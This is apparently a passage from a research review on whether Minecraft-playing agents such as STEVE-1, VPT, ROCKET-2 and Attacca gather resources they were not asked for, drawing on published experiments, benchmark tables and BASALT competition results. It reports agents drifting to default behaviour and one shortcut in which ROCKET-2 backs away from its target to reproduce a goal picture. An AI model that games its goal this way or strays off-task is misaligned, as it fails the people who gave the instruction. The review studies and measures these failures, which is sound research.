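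The default can survive an instruction without filling the inventory, because a log takes many attacks and a small change in probability at each step compounds. The agent described earlier, which continues chopping with probability 0.98 at each step, finishes a log about 30% of the time. If the instruction lowers that probability to 0.95, the agent finishes 5% of the time, and with guidance at λ = 1 it finishes about once in 2,000 attempts. The amount of dirt would fall much less, since dirt breaks quickly. An agent could therefore turn towards trees quite often and still collect almost no wood, so counting logs may understate the default's influence.

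An agent told to look at the sky can do so in a second, but the episode continues. In training, a new goal replaced the old one as soon as the player reached it, and the researchers had deleted the frames in which players did nothing. STEVE-1 therefore had few examples of what to do after reaching a goal when the instruction stays the same. If the agent returns to the default at all, it probably does so in the minutes after it has looked up.

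### Newer ways to give a goal

Later researchers mostly changed the form of the goal. Optimus-2's controller uses a vision-language model to read the goal, which is given as text. In *Optimus-2*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) attribute earlier failures to weak understanding of language. They gave VPT and STEVE-1 the instruction "I need some iron ores, what should I do?" and neither could understand it, while their own agent got the ore.

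Li and colleagues' training method nevertheless pulls the agent towards its default. It penalises the agent both for mispredicting the recorded action and for departing from the prediction of VPT, which doesn't see the goal. The prediction that minimises the total penalty is a weighted average of how often each action was recorded under the instruction and how often VPT would take it. If the two had equal weight, and VPT chopped 60% of the time in a situation where the recorded agent never did, that prediction would be to chop 30% of the time. The second penalty helps the agent learn VPT's skills, but it could also cause some unneeded gathering, which Li and colleagues did not test for.

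Much of their training data also came from STEVE-1. They had it carry out instructions that GPT-4 had written from a list of item names. STEVE-1's limited ability to follow instructions produced a lot of poor footage, so they discarded failures and runs longer than two minutes. The remaining 25,000 videos cover eight tasks, each of which is to collect a resource: logs, seeds, dirt, stone, iron, gold, diamonds or redstone.

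The same slant appears in hindsight relabelling by language models. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model to label stretches of play in Crafter, a simplified survival game, with instructions that the agent has completed. The prompt forbids instructions to move or explore and requires each instruction to mention an entity, such as a tree, a tool or a cow. Drinking water and waking up are allowed, but most of the examples involve collecting, making or placing things. An agent trained on these labels gets no practice at following instructions to explore.

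ROCKET-1 takes its goal as a mask instead of text. The mask outlines the target object on the agent's screen and is paired with a type of interaction, such as mining, using or approaching. Cai, Wang and colleagues argue in *ROCKET-1* that language conveys locations poorly, and their benchmark depends on locations. One task is to hunt the sheep in the right-hand pen and leave the one on the left alone. Over 12 tasks, VPT without any goal succeeded 7% of the time, STEVE-1 with text 19%, and ROCKET-1 95% when a person marked the targets. VPT's score is a useful baseline for how often the default alone happens to do what the task requires.

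Its labels are also cleaner than STEVE-1's. The method finds a moment when the player interacted with an object, such as by breaking a block, and traces that object backwards through the footage. In the version used for ROCKET-2, the trace stops when it meets another interaction. So if a player chops a tree and then hits a cow, the chopping does not get the label for the cow. This removes most of the mislabeling that affected STEVE-1. However, the agent can only receive goals about objects. A user can tell it to approach a house, which requires no items, but there is no obvious way to tell it to look at the sky.

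In ROCKET-2 (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a mask drawn on a picture from a different viewpoint specifies the target, so the target may be out of the agent's sight. The paper reports that behavioural cloning alone gave a success rate of 65% on three tasks, and that this rose to 94% when the model was also trained to predict whether the target was visible and where it was on the screen. Predicting a player's actions evidently gives a model only a weak incentive to use the goal, even when the goal is precise. The paper lists losing track of distant targets, stopping a step short and jittery movement as failures, but does not list ignoring the goal.

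Seo and Yoon (2026), in *Attacca*, found a subtler problem with ROCKET-2. They gave it a goal picture taken far from the diamond in the same world, so the agent couldn't reach the diamond and recreate the picture from the same place. In one run it identified the diamond correctly, walked up to it, then backed away until its view matched the picture. It succeeded 75% of the time with goal pictures taken close to the target, 24% with distant ones and 30% with pictures from another world. Seo and Yoon suggest that ROCKET-2 learned to reproduce the goal picture because its training pictures always came from the same recording as the actions. Their agent, Attacca, trains with pictures of the same type of object from other worlds, where this shortcut can't work. Their players also chose the requested target among other objects, so the training data includes examples where the scenery alone doesn't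 determine what to do.

Seo and Yoon also tested JARVIS-VLA, a vision-language model retrained on Minecraft that takes text and directly outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It directed about 73% of its mining at the requested type of block, compared with 9% for STEVE-1 with text, though both had trained on the same extra demonstrations. So text can steer an agent fairly well if a good enough network processes it, although JARVIS-VLA still seldom completed the task.

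*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) studies policies that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and cites earlier findings that they carry out a default task when the instruction is empty or gibberish. Like guidance, its remedy compares a prediction made with the instruction to one made without it. STEVE-1 exaggerates the difference between the two, while this method uses it to decide whether the robot should start moving at all. A Minecraft agent with such a check might stand still when its instruction made no difference to its prediction, which would prevent the gathering that comes from the default.

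Agents built on large language models can take goals in ordinary prose. The agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) control their characters by writing code, and their instructions describe the objective and the environment but contain no game strategy. They don't choose each key press by copying a player, so VPT's default doesn't directly affect them. If they gathered more than their objective required, the cause would more likely be what the language model had learned about how people play, or its own plan for reaching the objective.

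## What agents gather when told to look at the sky, swim or explore

Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 five instructions that need no items, such as "look at the sky", and six that involve breaking something: "dig as far as possible", "get dirt", "break leaves", "chop a tree", "collect seeds" and "break a flower".

The researchers ran ten episodes of two and a half minutes for each of the eleven instructions. They used the same ten worlds every time, so agents started in the same surroundings whatever their instruction. They ran the test once with written instructions and once with short video clips of the task. In every episode they recorded how far the agent got from its starting point and the largest number of logs, seeds and pieces of dirt it held at any time. As a baseline, they ran VPT for 110 episodes with no instruction.

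People gather most predictably in the first two and a half minutes of a game, and proficient players typically have stone tools by the end of it. This is long enough for an agent to show that it opens every game the way people do.

### What the agent did under each instruction

Lifshitz and colleagues also watched the videos from the runs with clips. For each episode they judged which of the eleven tasks the agent had carried out, regardless of its instruction, and they published the success rates as a grid. They warn that the judgments are subjective and may contain mistakes. Still, an agent that glanced upwards and then chopped trees would appear in the grid under both "sky" and "wood", which their automatic score would not show.

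The table below turns part of that grid into episodes out of ten. The last two rows are gathering tasks, for comparison.

| Instruction | Did the task | Broke wood | Got dirt | Got seeds | Broke a flower | Broke leaves | Opened inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the sky | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Go explore | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Go swimming | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
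| Go underwater | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open inventory | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Get dirt | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Chop a tree | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

In fifty episodes with goals that need no items, the agent broke wood once and a flower once, and it got dirt three times and seeds twice. These events occurred in at most seven episodes, since some may have happened in the same one.

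The most important result is that when told to "look at the sky", the agent looked up every time and never broke a log. Wood was within reach, since the agent chopped a tree in all ten worlds when told to. Hindsight relabelling could have taught it to chop trees on the way to looking up, but any such effect was too weak to show.

The agent also didn't go back to its default behaviour after looking up. The researchers counted no exploring in any of the ten episodes, although VPT mostly runs around when it has no instruction. Instead, the agent opened its inventory in all ten. When told to "open inventory", it looked at the sky in five of ten episodes, so the model seems to associate the two. Players open the inventory to start crafting, so this could be the first step of the usual opening, but the agent had broken no wood and had next to nothing to craft with. One guess is that the model associates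 the two because both clips show a nearly still picture. The researchers had deleted the frames in which players did nothing, and a player who is doing something without going anywhere is often in a menu.

Unneeded gathering was more common when the instruction was to break something else. Under the five breaking instructions other than "chop a tree", the agent broke wood in 8 of 50 episodes, four times when told to break leaves, three times when told to get dirt and once when told to collect seeds. Under "collect seeds" it got dirt in nine episodes and seeds in five. Most of this looks like a clumsy version of the requested task, since leaves grow next to logs and an agent that aims a little low at tall grass, the source of seeds, digs up dirt. The three episodes in which the agent broke wood when told to get dirt are harder to explain that way. They are the best candidates in the grid for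 a default behavior that the instruction failed to suppress.

Flowers don't grow everywhere, and the agent given the flower instruction broke one in only two of ten episodes. It broke no wood and got no dirt in any episode, even though it spent most of its time unable to reach its goal, which is when one might expect a habit of chopping trees to take over. It swam in seven episodes and collected seeds in three, perhaps because breaking grass is so similar to breaking a flower.

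### Three instructions that another one beat

For eight of the eleven behaviours, the instruction that asked for the behaviour produced it at least as often as any other instruction did. Lifshitz and colleagues report three exceptions: the agent broke wood more often than leaves, explored more than it swam, and was likelier to swim than to go underwater.

When told to "break leaves", the agent broke leaves in seven episodes and wood in four, so it did not prefer wood. When told to "chop a tree", it broke leaves in nine episodes, more than it did for "break leaves". This was not acquisitive, because the agent was gathering wood as instructed, leaves get in the way of the trunk, and they usually drop nothing when broken.

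The other two exceptions involve no items. The agent swam in nine episodes under "go explore" and in eight under "go swimming". It went underwater in five episodes under "go swimming" and in four under "go underwater". An agent that runs a long way tends to reach water, and one that swims tends to dip below the surface. Each gap is also only one episode out of ten, which could easily be chance.

The agent didn't collect things it had no use for in any of the three failures. If a pull towards resources had caused them, we would expect the agent to have chopped and dug when told to swim or explore. Instead, it mixed up the water and travel instructions with one another.

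### Fewer logs than with no instruction

The item counts show the same pattern. Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 pursued an item less when given an unrelated instruction than VPT did with no instruction. For example, STEVE-1 pursued logs less when told to "break a flower". So an unrelated instruction does seem to suppress the default gathering of wood.

The unconditional agent picks up a little wood and almost nothing else in this window, so an instruction can reduce its gathering very little. With the relevant written instruction, STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood as the unconditional agent, 22 times as many seeds and 75 times as much dirt. The scale on the chart of logs collected under written instructions stops short of 14, so the unconditional agent must have averaged fewer than three logs. By the same reasoning, it averaged less than one seed.

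For dirt they published the averages under several written instructions:

| Written instruction | Average dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| a longer version: "get dirt" followed by four similar phrases | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

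The unconditional agent gathered about 0.36 pieces of dirt per episode (26.7 divided by 75). STEVE-1 gathered 0.7 under "break a flower", which is not clearly different, since the interval runs from below zero to 1.6. Under "collect seeds" it gathered 2.7, and the whole interval lies above 0.36. So unrelated instructions don't reduce gathering for every pairing of item and instruction. "Collect seeds" increased the amount of dirt collected, probably because the agent aimed badly, since the grid shows it digging in all ten episodes under the seeds clip.

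The wording of an instruction also affects how much agents gather. Agents given the long version of "get dirt" collected nearly three times as much as those given the short one. The researchers lengthened only the instructions for dirt, wood and seeds, so we don't know how much better a longer version of "look at the sky" would have kept the agent on its goal.

The baseline has a bigger problem. The unconditional agent was VPT's early-game model, which collects several times as many logs as the basic model, while STEVE-1 was also trained on other gameplay. If STEVE-1 chops less by default than the early-game model, some of the drop in logs comes from the difference between the agents rather than the instruction. A fairer baseline was available, since STEVE-1 can run without a goal, as its guidance method requires. The comparison between "look at the sky" and "chop a tree" avoids this problem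 because the same agent played both in the same worlds.

### OpenAI's larger test

OpenAI's earlier experiment with captions covered far more play than STEVE-1's but fewer goals that need no items. Its 1,000 episodes for each of seven sentences add up to about 580 hours of play, while the episodes for STEVE-1's eleven written instructions add up to less than five hours. Two of OpenAI's sentences need no items, "I'm going to explore" and "I'm going to find water". The others were about digging, dirt, seeds, chopping wood and making a house.

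The researchers counted only oak logs. The agent gathered fewer than usual when given the sentence about finding water, and the researchers suspected this was because no trees grow in water. Their remark implies that the result for water differed from those for the other sentences. The agent apparently gathered about as much wood when told it was going to explore as it did under "I'm going to collect dirt". Exploring needs no resources, so the agent didn't need this wood. This result comes from the test with by far the larger sample.

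This fits other evidence that the captioned agent barely responded to its captions. STEVE-1's researchers used its results for comparison, and the multiples they reported imply that, when told to chop wood, it collected only about 1.1 times as many logs as the unconditional early-game model, in twice the time. The same calculation for dirt gives a factor of about 23. These figures are rough because the models differ in size and training, but they suggest that the captioned agent's wood was mostly what a VPT model collects anyway.

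Together, the two tests suggest that unneeded gathering depends on how strongly the instruction steers the agent. When told to explore, the weakly steered agent kept chopping wood, while the strongly steered one broke none in ten episodes. A steady desire for wood would presumably be harder to turn off by changing the form of the goal. But STEVE-1 also differs from the captioned agent in other ways, and no one has run the same agent at both steering strengths under a goal that needs no items.

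OpenAI's remark about trees is also a reason for caution about STEVE-1's results. An agent in the middle of a lake can't chop wood, so STEVE-1's limited gathering under "go swimming" and "go underwater" is weak evidence of restraint. The same is true of "go explore", under which it swam in nine out of ten episodes. It swam in only three episodes under "look at the sky" and in none under "open inventory", so the results for those two instructions are stronger evidence.

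### What the counts leave out

With only ten episodes per instruction, an agent that has a 10% chance of chopping a tree in each episode would still chop none about a third of the time. Pooling the five instructions that need no items gives fifty episodes and a more reliable result, though the agent usually ended up in water under three of the five instructions.

The results also come from a heavily steered agent, since Lifshitz and colleagues set guidance at 6 or 7, values that suit collecting items. With no guidance, STEVE-1 might show much more of its default behavior.

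The inventory counts can also miss some of what the agents did. The researchers tracked logs, seeds and dirt, so stone, food and anything crafted would have gone uncounted. They took the highest number held at one time, which can miss items that the agent picked up and then placed or used. An agent told to look at the sky that instead hit a tree for two seconds and wandered off would have zero logs and no mark in the grid for breaking wood, since a log takes about three seconds to break.

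Counts can also suggest intent where there was none. Dirt in the inventory may come from a search for dirt or from a badly aimed swing at some grass. Judging each action separately would help with both problems. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, human annotators decide whether each step departs from what the user originally wanted, taking earlier steps into account but not judging the run as a whole. Annotators could mark the two seconds at the tree in a Minecraft video the same way. They would still have trouble telling whether an agent aimed badly or was pursuing the wrong goal, but a swing that lands on the dirt under a tuft of grass looks different from a walk across a field to a tree.

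### Successes that touch nothing else

In October 2026, Seo and Yoon scored their agent Attacca and its rivals on *clean success*, which requires an agent to complete the task without ever interacting with an object of the wrong class. In the mining task, the agent must break the target block without breaking blocks of other classes. In the hunting task, it must kill the right animal and no bystander. In the placing task, it must fill every target position and put no blocks anywhere else. The scoring program checks this using the state of the game, which the agent can't see.

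Each task has ten target classes, three of which the agents did not see in training. The target starts out of view, with objects of other classes around it. Each agent played 200 episodes per task. Seo and Yoon also report *interaction precision*, the share of an episode's interactions that involved the target class. The table gives clean success, then precision, for agents trained on the same demonstrations.

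| Agent | Form of the goal | Mining | Hunting | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | text | 0.5% / 9.1% | 5.5% / 18.0% | 0% / 4.2% |
| STEVE-1 | video clip | 2.0% / 21.0% | 4.0% / 15.8% | 0% / 0% |
| GROOT | video clip | 1.0% / 11.8% | 4.0% / 12.7% | 0% / 0.2% |
| JARVIS-VLA | text | 8.0% / 72.7% | 16.5% / 46.8% | 8.5% / 52.1% |
| ROCKET-2 | image from another world | 23.5% / 73.9% | 18.5% / 55.8% | 22.5% / 56.7% |
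| Attacca | image from another world | 39.0% / 77.8% | 47.5% / 72.5% | 47.0% / 57.9% |

The mining column is the relevant one for gathering, because breaking a block can add it to the inventory, while placing one removes it. With a text goal, over 90% of STEVE-1's mining went to blocks it had no instruction to mine. Even Attacca, whose training demonstrations show players interacting only with the requested target, did about 22% of its mining on other blocks.

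These rates of off-target mining are high, in contrast to STEVE-1's near-perfect restraint under "look at the sky". The tasks explain most of the difference. Seo and Yoon's tasks always require interacting with an object, so an agent that can't tell coal ore from iron ore will mine the wrong one while trying to follow the instruction. This is a mistake about which resource to gather, under a goal that does need one. A low score could therefore reflect poor recognition or aim at least as easily as a tendency to gather unneeded resources.

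Clean success alone is also a poor measure of how much an agent wrongly gathered. In mining, JARVIS-VLA's precision was close to Attacca's (72.7% against 77.8%), but it had a fifth as many clean successes. An agent that never finds the ore fails on this score just as much as one that grabs everything on the way to it.

One result does look like a trace of the old default. In a longer test, the agent has to mine an oak log, then mine diamond ore, then open a crafting table. STEVE-1 with a video clip completed the log stage in 58% of 50 episodes, about the same as the retrained ROCKET-2 (56%). In the other test, its success rate at mining ores was only 2%, compared with 23.5% for ROCKET-2. STEVE-1 is much better at gathering logs, which VPT already did, than at anything else. It completed the diamond stage in only one of the 50 episodes.

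What the agent did after the switch in the other episodes matters because continuing to chop once its goal had changed would mean it was gathering wood out of habit. Seo and Yoon traced the paths of only two agents at this stage, Attacca and ROCKET-2. ROCKET-2 saw the diamond ore in 27 of the 28 episodes that reached this stage and completed the task in 4 of them. In the rest, it lost sight of the diamonds and wandered around the arena until its 600 steps ran out. Only the success rate is available for STEVE-1. The scoring program can already identify which blocks an agent breaks, and STEVE-1 accepts text, so running that program on STEVE-1 with "look at the sky" as the goal would give an exact count of the blocks it broke unnecessarily.

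## Building with supplied materials and the BASALT tasks

To test whether an agent gathers more than it needs, an experimenter can start it with enough blocks to build a house and see whether it uses them or looks for more. The organisers of the BASALT competitions supplied materials this way in three of their four tasks and had people judge the results.

BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) chose fuzzy tasks described in a short English text, because agents can usually score on a hand-written reward in ways its designer did not intend. Competitors got recordings of people doing each task and could use almost any method. They submitted a separate agent for each task, so no agent had to follow an instruction. BASALT therefore tests whether training for one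 task removes the habit of gathering, but it provides little evidence about whether an instruction can override that habit.

### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the text that competitors saw in 2022. The table gives the central phrases.

| Task and time limit | Wording | Starting items | Bans | Is gathering needed? |
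|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave (3 minutes) | "Look around for a cave", then press Escape once inside | None listed | Digging down from the surface to find one | No |
| Make a waterfall (5 minutes) | "build a beautiful waterfall", then move to "take a scenic picture" of it | Water bucket, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, stone shovel | None | No |
| Build an animal pen (5 minutes) | "build an animal pen next to one of the houses in a village", with a gate and at least two animals of one kind | Fences, fence gates, carrots, wheat seeds, wheat | Harming the village, mixing kinds of animal | No, and taking animals from existing pens is forbidden |
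| Build a village house (12 minutes) | "build a new house in the style of the village", then show it from all sides | Building materials to suit different kinds of village | Harming the village | Sometimes useful, but forbidden from village buildings |

The 2021 tasks were nearly the same. Agents took the "picture" by throwing a snowball, and they had two buckets of water for the waterfall. One bucket is enough for a large waterfall, and two give a player an endless supply, so the agents didn't have to fetch any.

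Finding a cave is the clearest test of the four, because no item helps with it and the rules forbid the most obvious use of a pickaxe. In the waterfall task, an agent may pick up some stone or dirt while it climbs or reshapes the slope, but it has no reason to collect either. The pen task supplies fences and food to lure the animals. Players may also level the ground and kill animals of the wrong kind that wander in, so an agent might end up with dirt and meat without setting out to gather them.

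Gathering is hardest to interpret in the house task. Players are told to take advantage of the items in their inventory, but they may also craft new blocks, and might reasonably fetch more of a material to match the neighbouring houses. An agent that chopped a tree outside the village could therefore be doing the task well. However, the nearest planks and stone are in the neighbouring houses, and taking them would break the rules, which count damaging those houses as harm to the village.

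### How people judged the agents

In both years, judges watched pairs of videos of different players attempting the same task in the same world, and for each pair chose the better player or called it a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned these choices into a score for each player. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that 0 is roughly the average player in that year's comparison and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

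In 2021, the judges were a small group of contractors, who called a draw in 80% of comparisons. In 2022, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and tested their knowledge of Minecraft. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers, leaving 3,049 comparisons by 65 people. Judges called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% for both the pen and the house, the two tasks that supply the most building material.

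*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, released these comparisons with almost 14,000 recordings of people doing the tasks. Judges answered specific questions as well as choosing a winner. For the house, the questions included whether the player harmed the village, who was better at removing unnecessary blocks or never placing them, and who used the right types of block. For the cave, one question was who moved more efficiently.

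No task had a question about collecting things the player did not need. An agent that stopped to chop a tree on its way to a cave would probably do badly on efficiency, but so would one that got stuck against the tree. Judges could mention unneeded gathering only in the written justification, of at least 100 characters, that they gave for each choice.

### What the entries did

The organisers supplied a baseline each year. The 2021 baseline was an agent trained by behavioural cloning on the recordings for each task. In the waterfall task it learned to go near existing waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but seldom made one. Shah, Wild and colleagues suggest this was because players place water in only a tiny fraction of their recorded actions.

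The 2021 winners mostly worked around this problem. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first-placed team, KAIROS, trained a network only to walk to a suitable spot and used hand-written routines for steps it could not learn. Before training, the team removed every action except movement from the recordings, so the network could not have learned to chop trees from them. The runner-up, Obsidian, relied on imitation alone. Its agent's memory helped it stay near its waterfall after placing the water. No team made much progress on the house, and all the entries scored roughly the same on it.

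The 2022 baseline was VPT, retrained on the recordings for each task. It is the most informative entry on gathering because it started with VPT's learned behaviours and the organisers added no rules to suppress them. The table compares its normalised scores with those of the three winning teams, the better of two expert humans, and an agent that pressed keys at random.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
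|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| VPT-based baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The baseline easily beat the random agent but was far behind the humans on every task. In their retrospective, Milani and colleagues report that all the 2022 entries could find their way around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether they acted coherently. They do not mention gathering as a difference.

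GoUp did best on the house task by scripting the construction instead of leaving it to a network. The team used a retrained VPT to walk around, an image classifier to spot a flat area, and scripts to put up the pillars, walls and doors. If the ground was uneven, a script dug or placed blocks to level it, so the agent may have picked up dirt, but only as a result of levelling. Any unneeded chopping would have had to come from VPT during the walking.

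UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its current situation and copied what the player did next, until the two scenes diverged or 128 steps (about six seconds) had passed. It would therefore gather resources in places similar to those where the players had gathered them. Voggite's agent learned by behavioral cloning, but the team gave rare actions more weight in training and made the agent less likely to walk forward once it had begun to build.

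### Did any entry gather instead of doing its task?

Neither retrospective describes an entry that chopped trees or mined instead of doing its task. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the organisers wrote mainly about methods and rankings and did not publish counts of what the agents collected.

In BEDD, Milani and colleagues print four of the judges' justifications, one drawn at random for each task. The cave judge complained that one player had stopped playing. The waterfall judge wrote that one player could not climb the side of a mountain. The pen judge wrote that one player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The fourth judge preferred a player who built a house, though out of the wrong type of block. None of the four mentions a player that went off to gather resources. Four comments out of 3,049 are too few to rule out unneeded gathering, but the rest are public,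 about 114,000 words in all. Searching them for "tree", "wood" and "mining" and then watching the matching videos would be an easy way to look for it.

The question about harming the village is the closest the judges came to assessing forbidden gathering, since their examples of harm included taking animals from pens and damaging houses. But attacking villagers and accidentally wrecking a farm also count as harm, so the answers don't measure how often an agent took materials. An incompetent agent can also score well, since one that wanders about and never builds has little reason to knock down a wall. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do best on this question and poorly on all the others.

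### People with full inventories

Agents can be compared with recordings of people doing the same tasks. Twenty contractors made most of these recordings. All twenty had already recorded other Minecraft play, so they were used to collecting wood at the start of a game.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 5,466 | 60 seconds |
| Make a waterfall | 4,176 | 84 seconds |
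| Build an animal pen | 2,708 | 119 seconds |
| Build a village house | 778 | 391 seconds |

The lengths suggest that people skipped the usual opening when the task made it pointless. A proficient player takes about 50 seconds to make a crafting table, so if the contractors had regularly made one first, they would have had about ten seconds left to find a cave. The waterfall and pen tasks were also too short, on average, for players to work their way up to stone tools. However, players already had stone tools for the waterfall, and they may have picked up a few items without noticeably changing the averages.

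At least one person gathered resources instead. Milani and colleagues sorted the recordings by various measures and checked the extremes. They found a cave episode in which the player seemed to be just playing Minecraft, making stone tools and the like, without looking for a cave. They did not check every recording by hand, so there may be others, but they estimate that odd episodes of all kinds make up less than 1% of the data.

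More often, players carried on after the task was done. In 67 cave episodes, the player found a cave, explored it instead of ending the game, and then left to look for others. Some players finished their waterfall and stared at it for three minutes until time ran out. Milani and colleagues do not report whether the cave explorers collected anything. An agent trained on such recordings could learn to return to ordinary play after reaching its goal, so unneeded gathering late in an episode would not necessarily come from VPT's original training.

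Only the house task gave people both a large supply of blocks and enough time to gather more. Players clicked the right mouse button around 180 times in a typical house episode, which Milani and colleagues use as a rough count of blocks placed. Over 391 seconds, that is about one click every two seconds, so people probably spent much of the episode building. They could still have spent a minute or two collecting wood, about as long as OpenAI's house-builders often spent on tools.

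None of the competition papers reports how many items people collected when they started with building materials. Milani and colleagues counted right clicks and movement keys, but not left clicks, which break blocks. Shah, Wild and colleagues describe recordings from the 2021 competition that would provide more direct evidence, because they include the player's inventory and every item collected at each moment. Researchers could use them to count how often people with a full set of fences or planks still chopped a tree, then compare agents with that rate. Without the comparison, an agent that fetched three extra logs for a house might seem unusually inclined to gather resources, even if people do the same.

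### A tower and some planks

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the reverse situation with STEVE-1, giving it goals that need materials but no materials to start with. They used video clips to instruct it to build a tower or make wooden planks. The agent almost never succeeded when given the goal directly. When they first asked for the materials (dirt for the tower, logs for the planks) and switched to the real goal after a fixed number of steps, it built a tower 50% of the time and made planks 70% of the time.

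An agent that reasoned about means and ends would have collected the dirt without being told, and so would an agent with a strong tendency to collect things whatever its instruction. STEVE-1 mostly showed neither that reasoning nor that tendency. It sometimes collected logs, probably because its clip showed a log tower, but otherwise it failed by gathering too little.

The agent's behavior after the switch is just as relevant, because by then it had materials and an instruction to use them. On average, its dirt count began to fall and its height began to rise as it built the tower. In the planks test, its log count fell at once and its plank count rose. If the agent had kept gathering out of habit, its stock of dirt or logs would have kept rising. Because these are averages, it may still have done so in a few episodes, and the published results do not show what happened in the half of the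 tower episodes that failed.

The success rates rose steadily as STEVE-1 trained on more data. The researchers suggest this is because every step in a chain has to work. For example, if an agent gathers enough dirt in 70% of episodes and then builds properly in 70% of those, it succeeds in only 49%. A failed tower could therefore mean that the agent gathered too little dirt, or that it had enough and stacked it badly.

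### Building in the MCU benchmark

MCU (2025) reports newer results for agents that start with what they need. GPT-4o writes each task's starting conditions and varies details such as the arrangement of items. A second step checks that the task is possible.

GPT-4o also scores the videos. Its criteria include "action control", which penalises unnecessary actions, and "material usage", which is how well the agent selects and applies its materials. These ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with those of expert players. They don't directly measure gathering, since an agent could choose the right blocks and still collect more of them. GPT-4o receives only one frame in 30, or one every 1.5 seconds, so the frames would normally show an agent chopping a log but could miss it breaking a block of dirt.

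Zheng and colleagues gave four agents five building tasks and ran each task in 30 random worlds. The scores in the table measure "task progress" from 0 (very poor) to 1 (excellent). GROOT received a video of the task and STEVE-1 received a text description. The two versions of VPT, one trained only by copying players and the other also trained with a reward for diamonds, received no instruction.

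| Agent | Pillar | Cave | Nether portal | Snow golem | Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| STEVE-1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VPT, copying only | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| VPT, diamond reward | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

A nether portal is an obsidian frame that leads to another world, and a snow golem is a creature that players make from snow blocks and a pumpkin. GROOT built the snow golem fairly well, and STEVE-1 did best on the pillar, which is similar to a tower. The low scores are harder to interpret, because both versions of VPT scored higher than GROOT and STEVE-1 on the waterfall even though VPT had no information about what to build. A score of about 0.2 may mostly reflect credit for moving around with the right items.

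GROOT's action control score on the nether portal task was 0.50, the highest of the six tasks for which Zheng and colleagues report one. The score fell to 0.40 when they made the task harder. So there is no sign that GROOT strayed more when it had building materials than when it was fighting skeletons (0.25) or making a cake (0.31).

One comparison in MCU suggests that an agent can do better when it has to gather materials. The version of VPT trained with the diamond reward scored 0.90 for making a crafting table from scratch, but only 0.50 in the ordinary version of the task, which should have been easier because MCU normally supplies the ingredients in such tasks. Each of the other three agents scored the same in both versions, between 0.30 and 0.45.

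Zheng and colleagues say that this version of VPT does well on tasks that match its training and much worse on others. It always began training with an empty inventory, so one already full of ingredients was unfamiliar. It may have ignored the materials and gone to chop a tree, which would be unneeded gathering, or it may have failed to open the right menu. The scoring also complicates the comparison, since the from-scratch version of the task can give credit for chopping wood. A count of logs in the ordinary version of the task would distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't report one.

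Building is still hard for newer agents. Even Attacca, the best agent Seo and Yoon tested in 2026, had a clean success in fewer than half of its placing episodes.

### Why failing to build is not evidence of acquisitiveness

An agent that has a full inventory but fails to build a house has not used its resources, which is different from trying to get more. Several causes of this failure have nothing to do with gathering, and the most important is probably that building actions are rare in the training data.

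The average waterfall recording in BEDD lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps at 20 steps a second. If the player pours the water in one of those steps, a model that never pours water is still right about pouring in 99.9% of them. Behavioural cloning penalises the model little for missing the remaining step, though the whole task depends on it. In the house task, right clicks occur in roughly 2% of steps (180 of about 7,800), and the agent also has to click in the right places and in a sensible order. One misplaced wall can spoil the house, whereas an agent that misses a tree can try the next one.

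This difference in difficulty also distorts comparisons between goals. An agent may chop trees well and build badly because its training data contained much more chopping than building, and this uneven skill looks like a preference for gathering. To show a preference, the agent would have to gather when it could build. The clearest case would be an agent that builds reliably with ten planks in its inventory but collects more when it has a hundred.

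The usual measure of gathering, the largest number of an item held at any time, needs adjusting when the agent starts with materials. An agent that starts with 64 planks and never moves scores 64. Subtracting the starting amount corrects this but can miss planks collected later. An agent that uses 40 of its 64 planks and then collects 30 more never holds more than 64, so it scores 0. The experimenter has to count each item as the agent picks it up.

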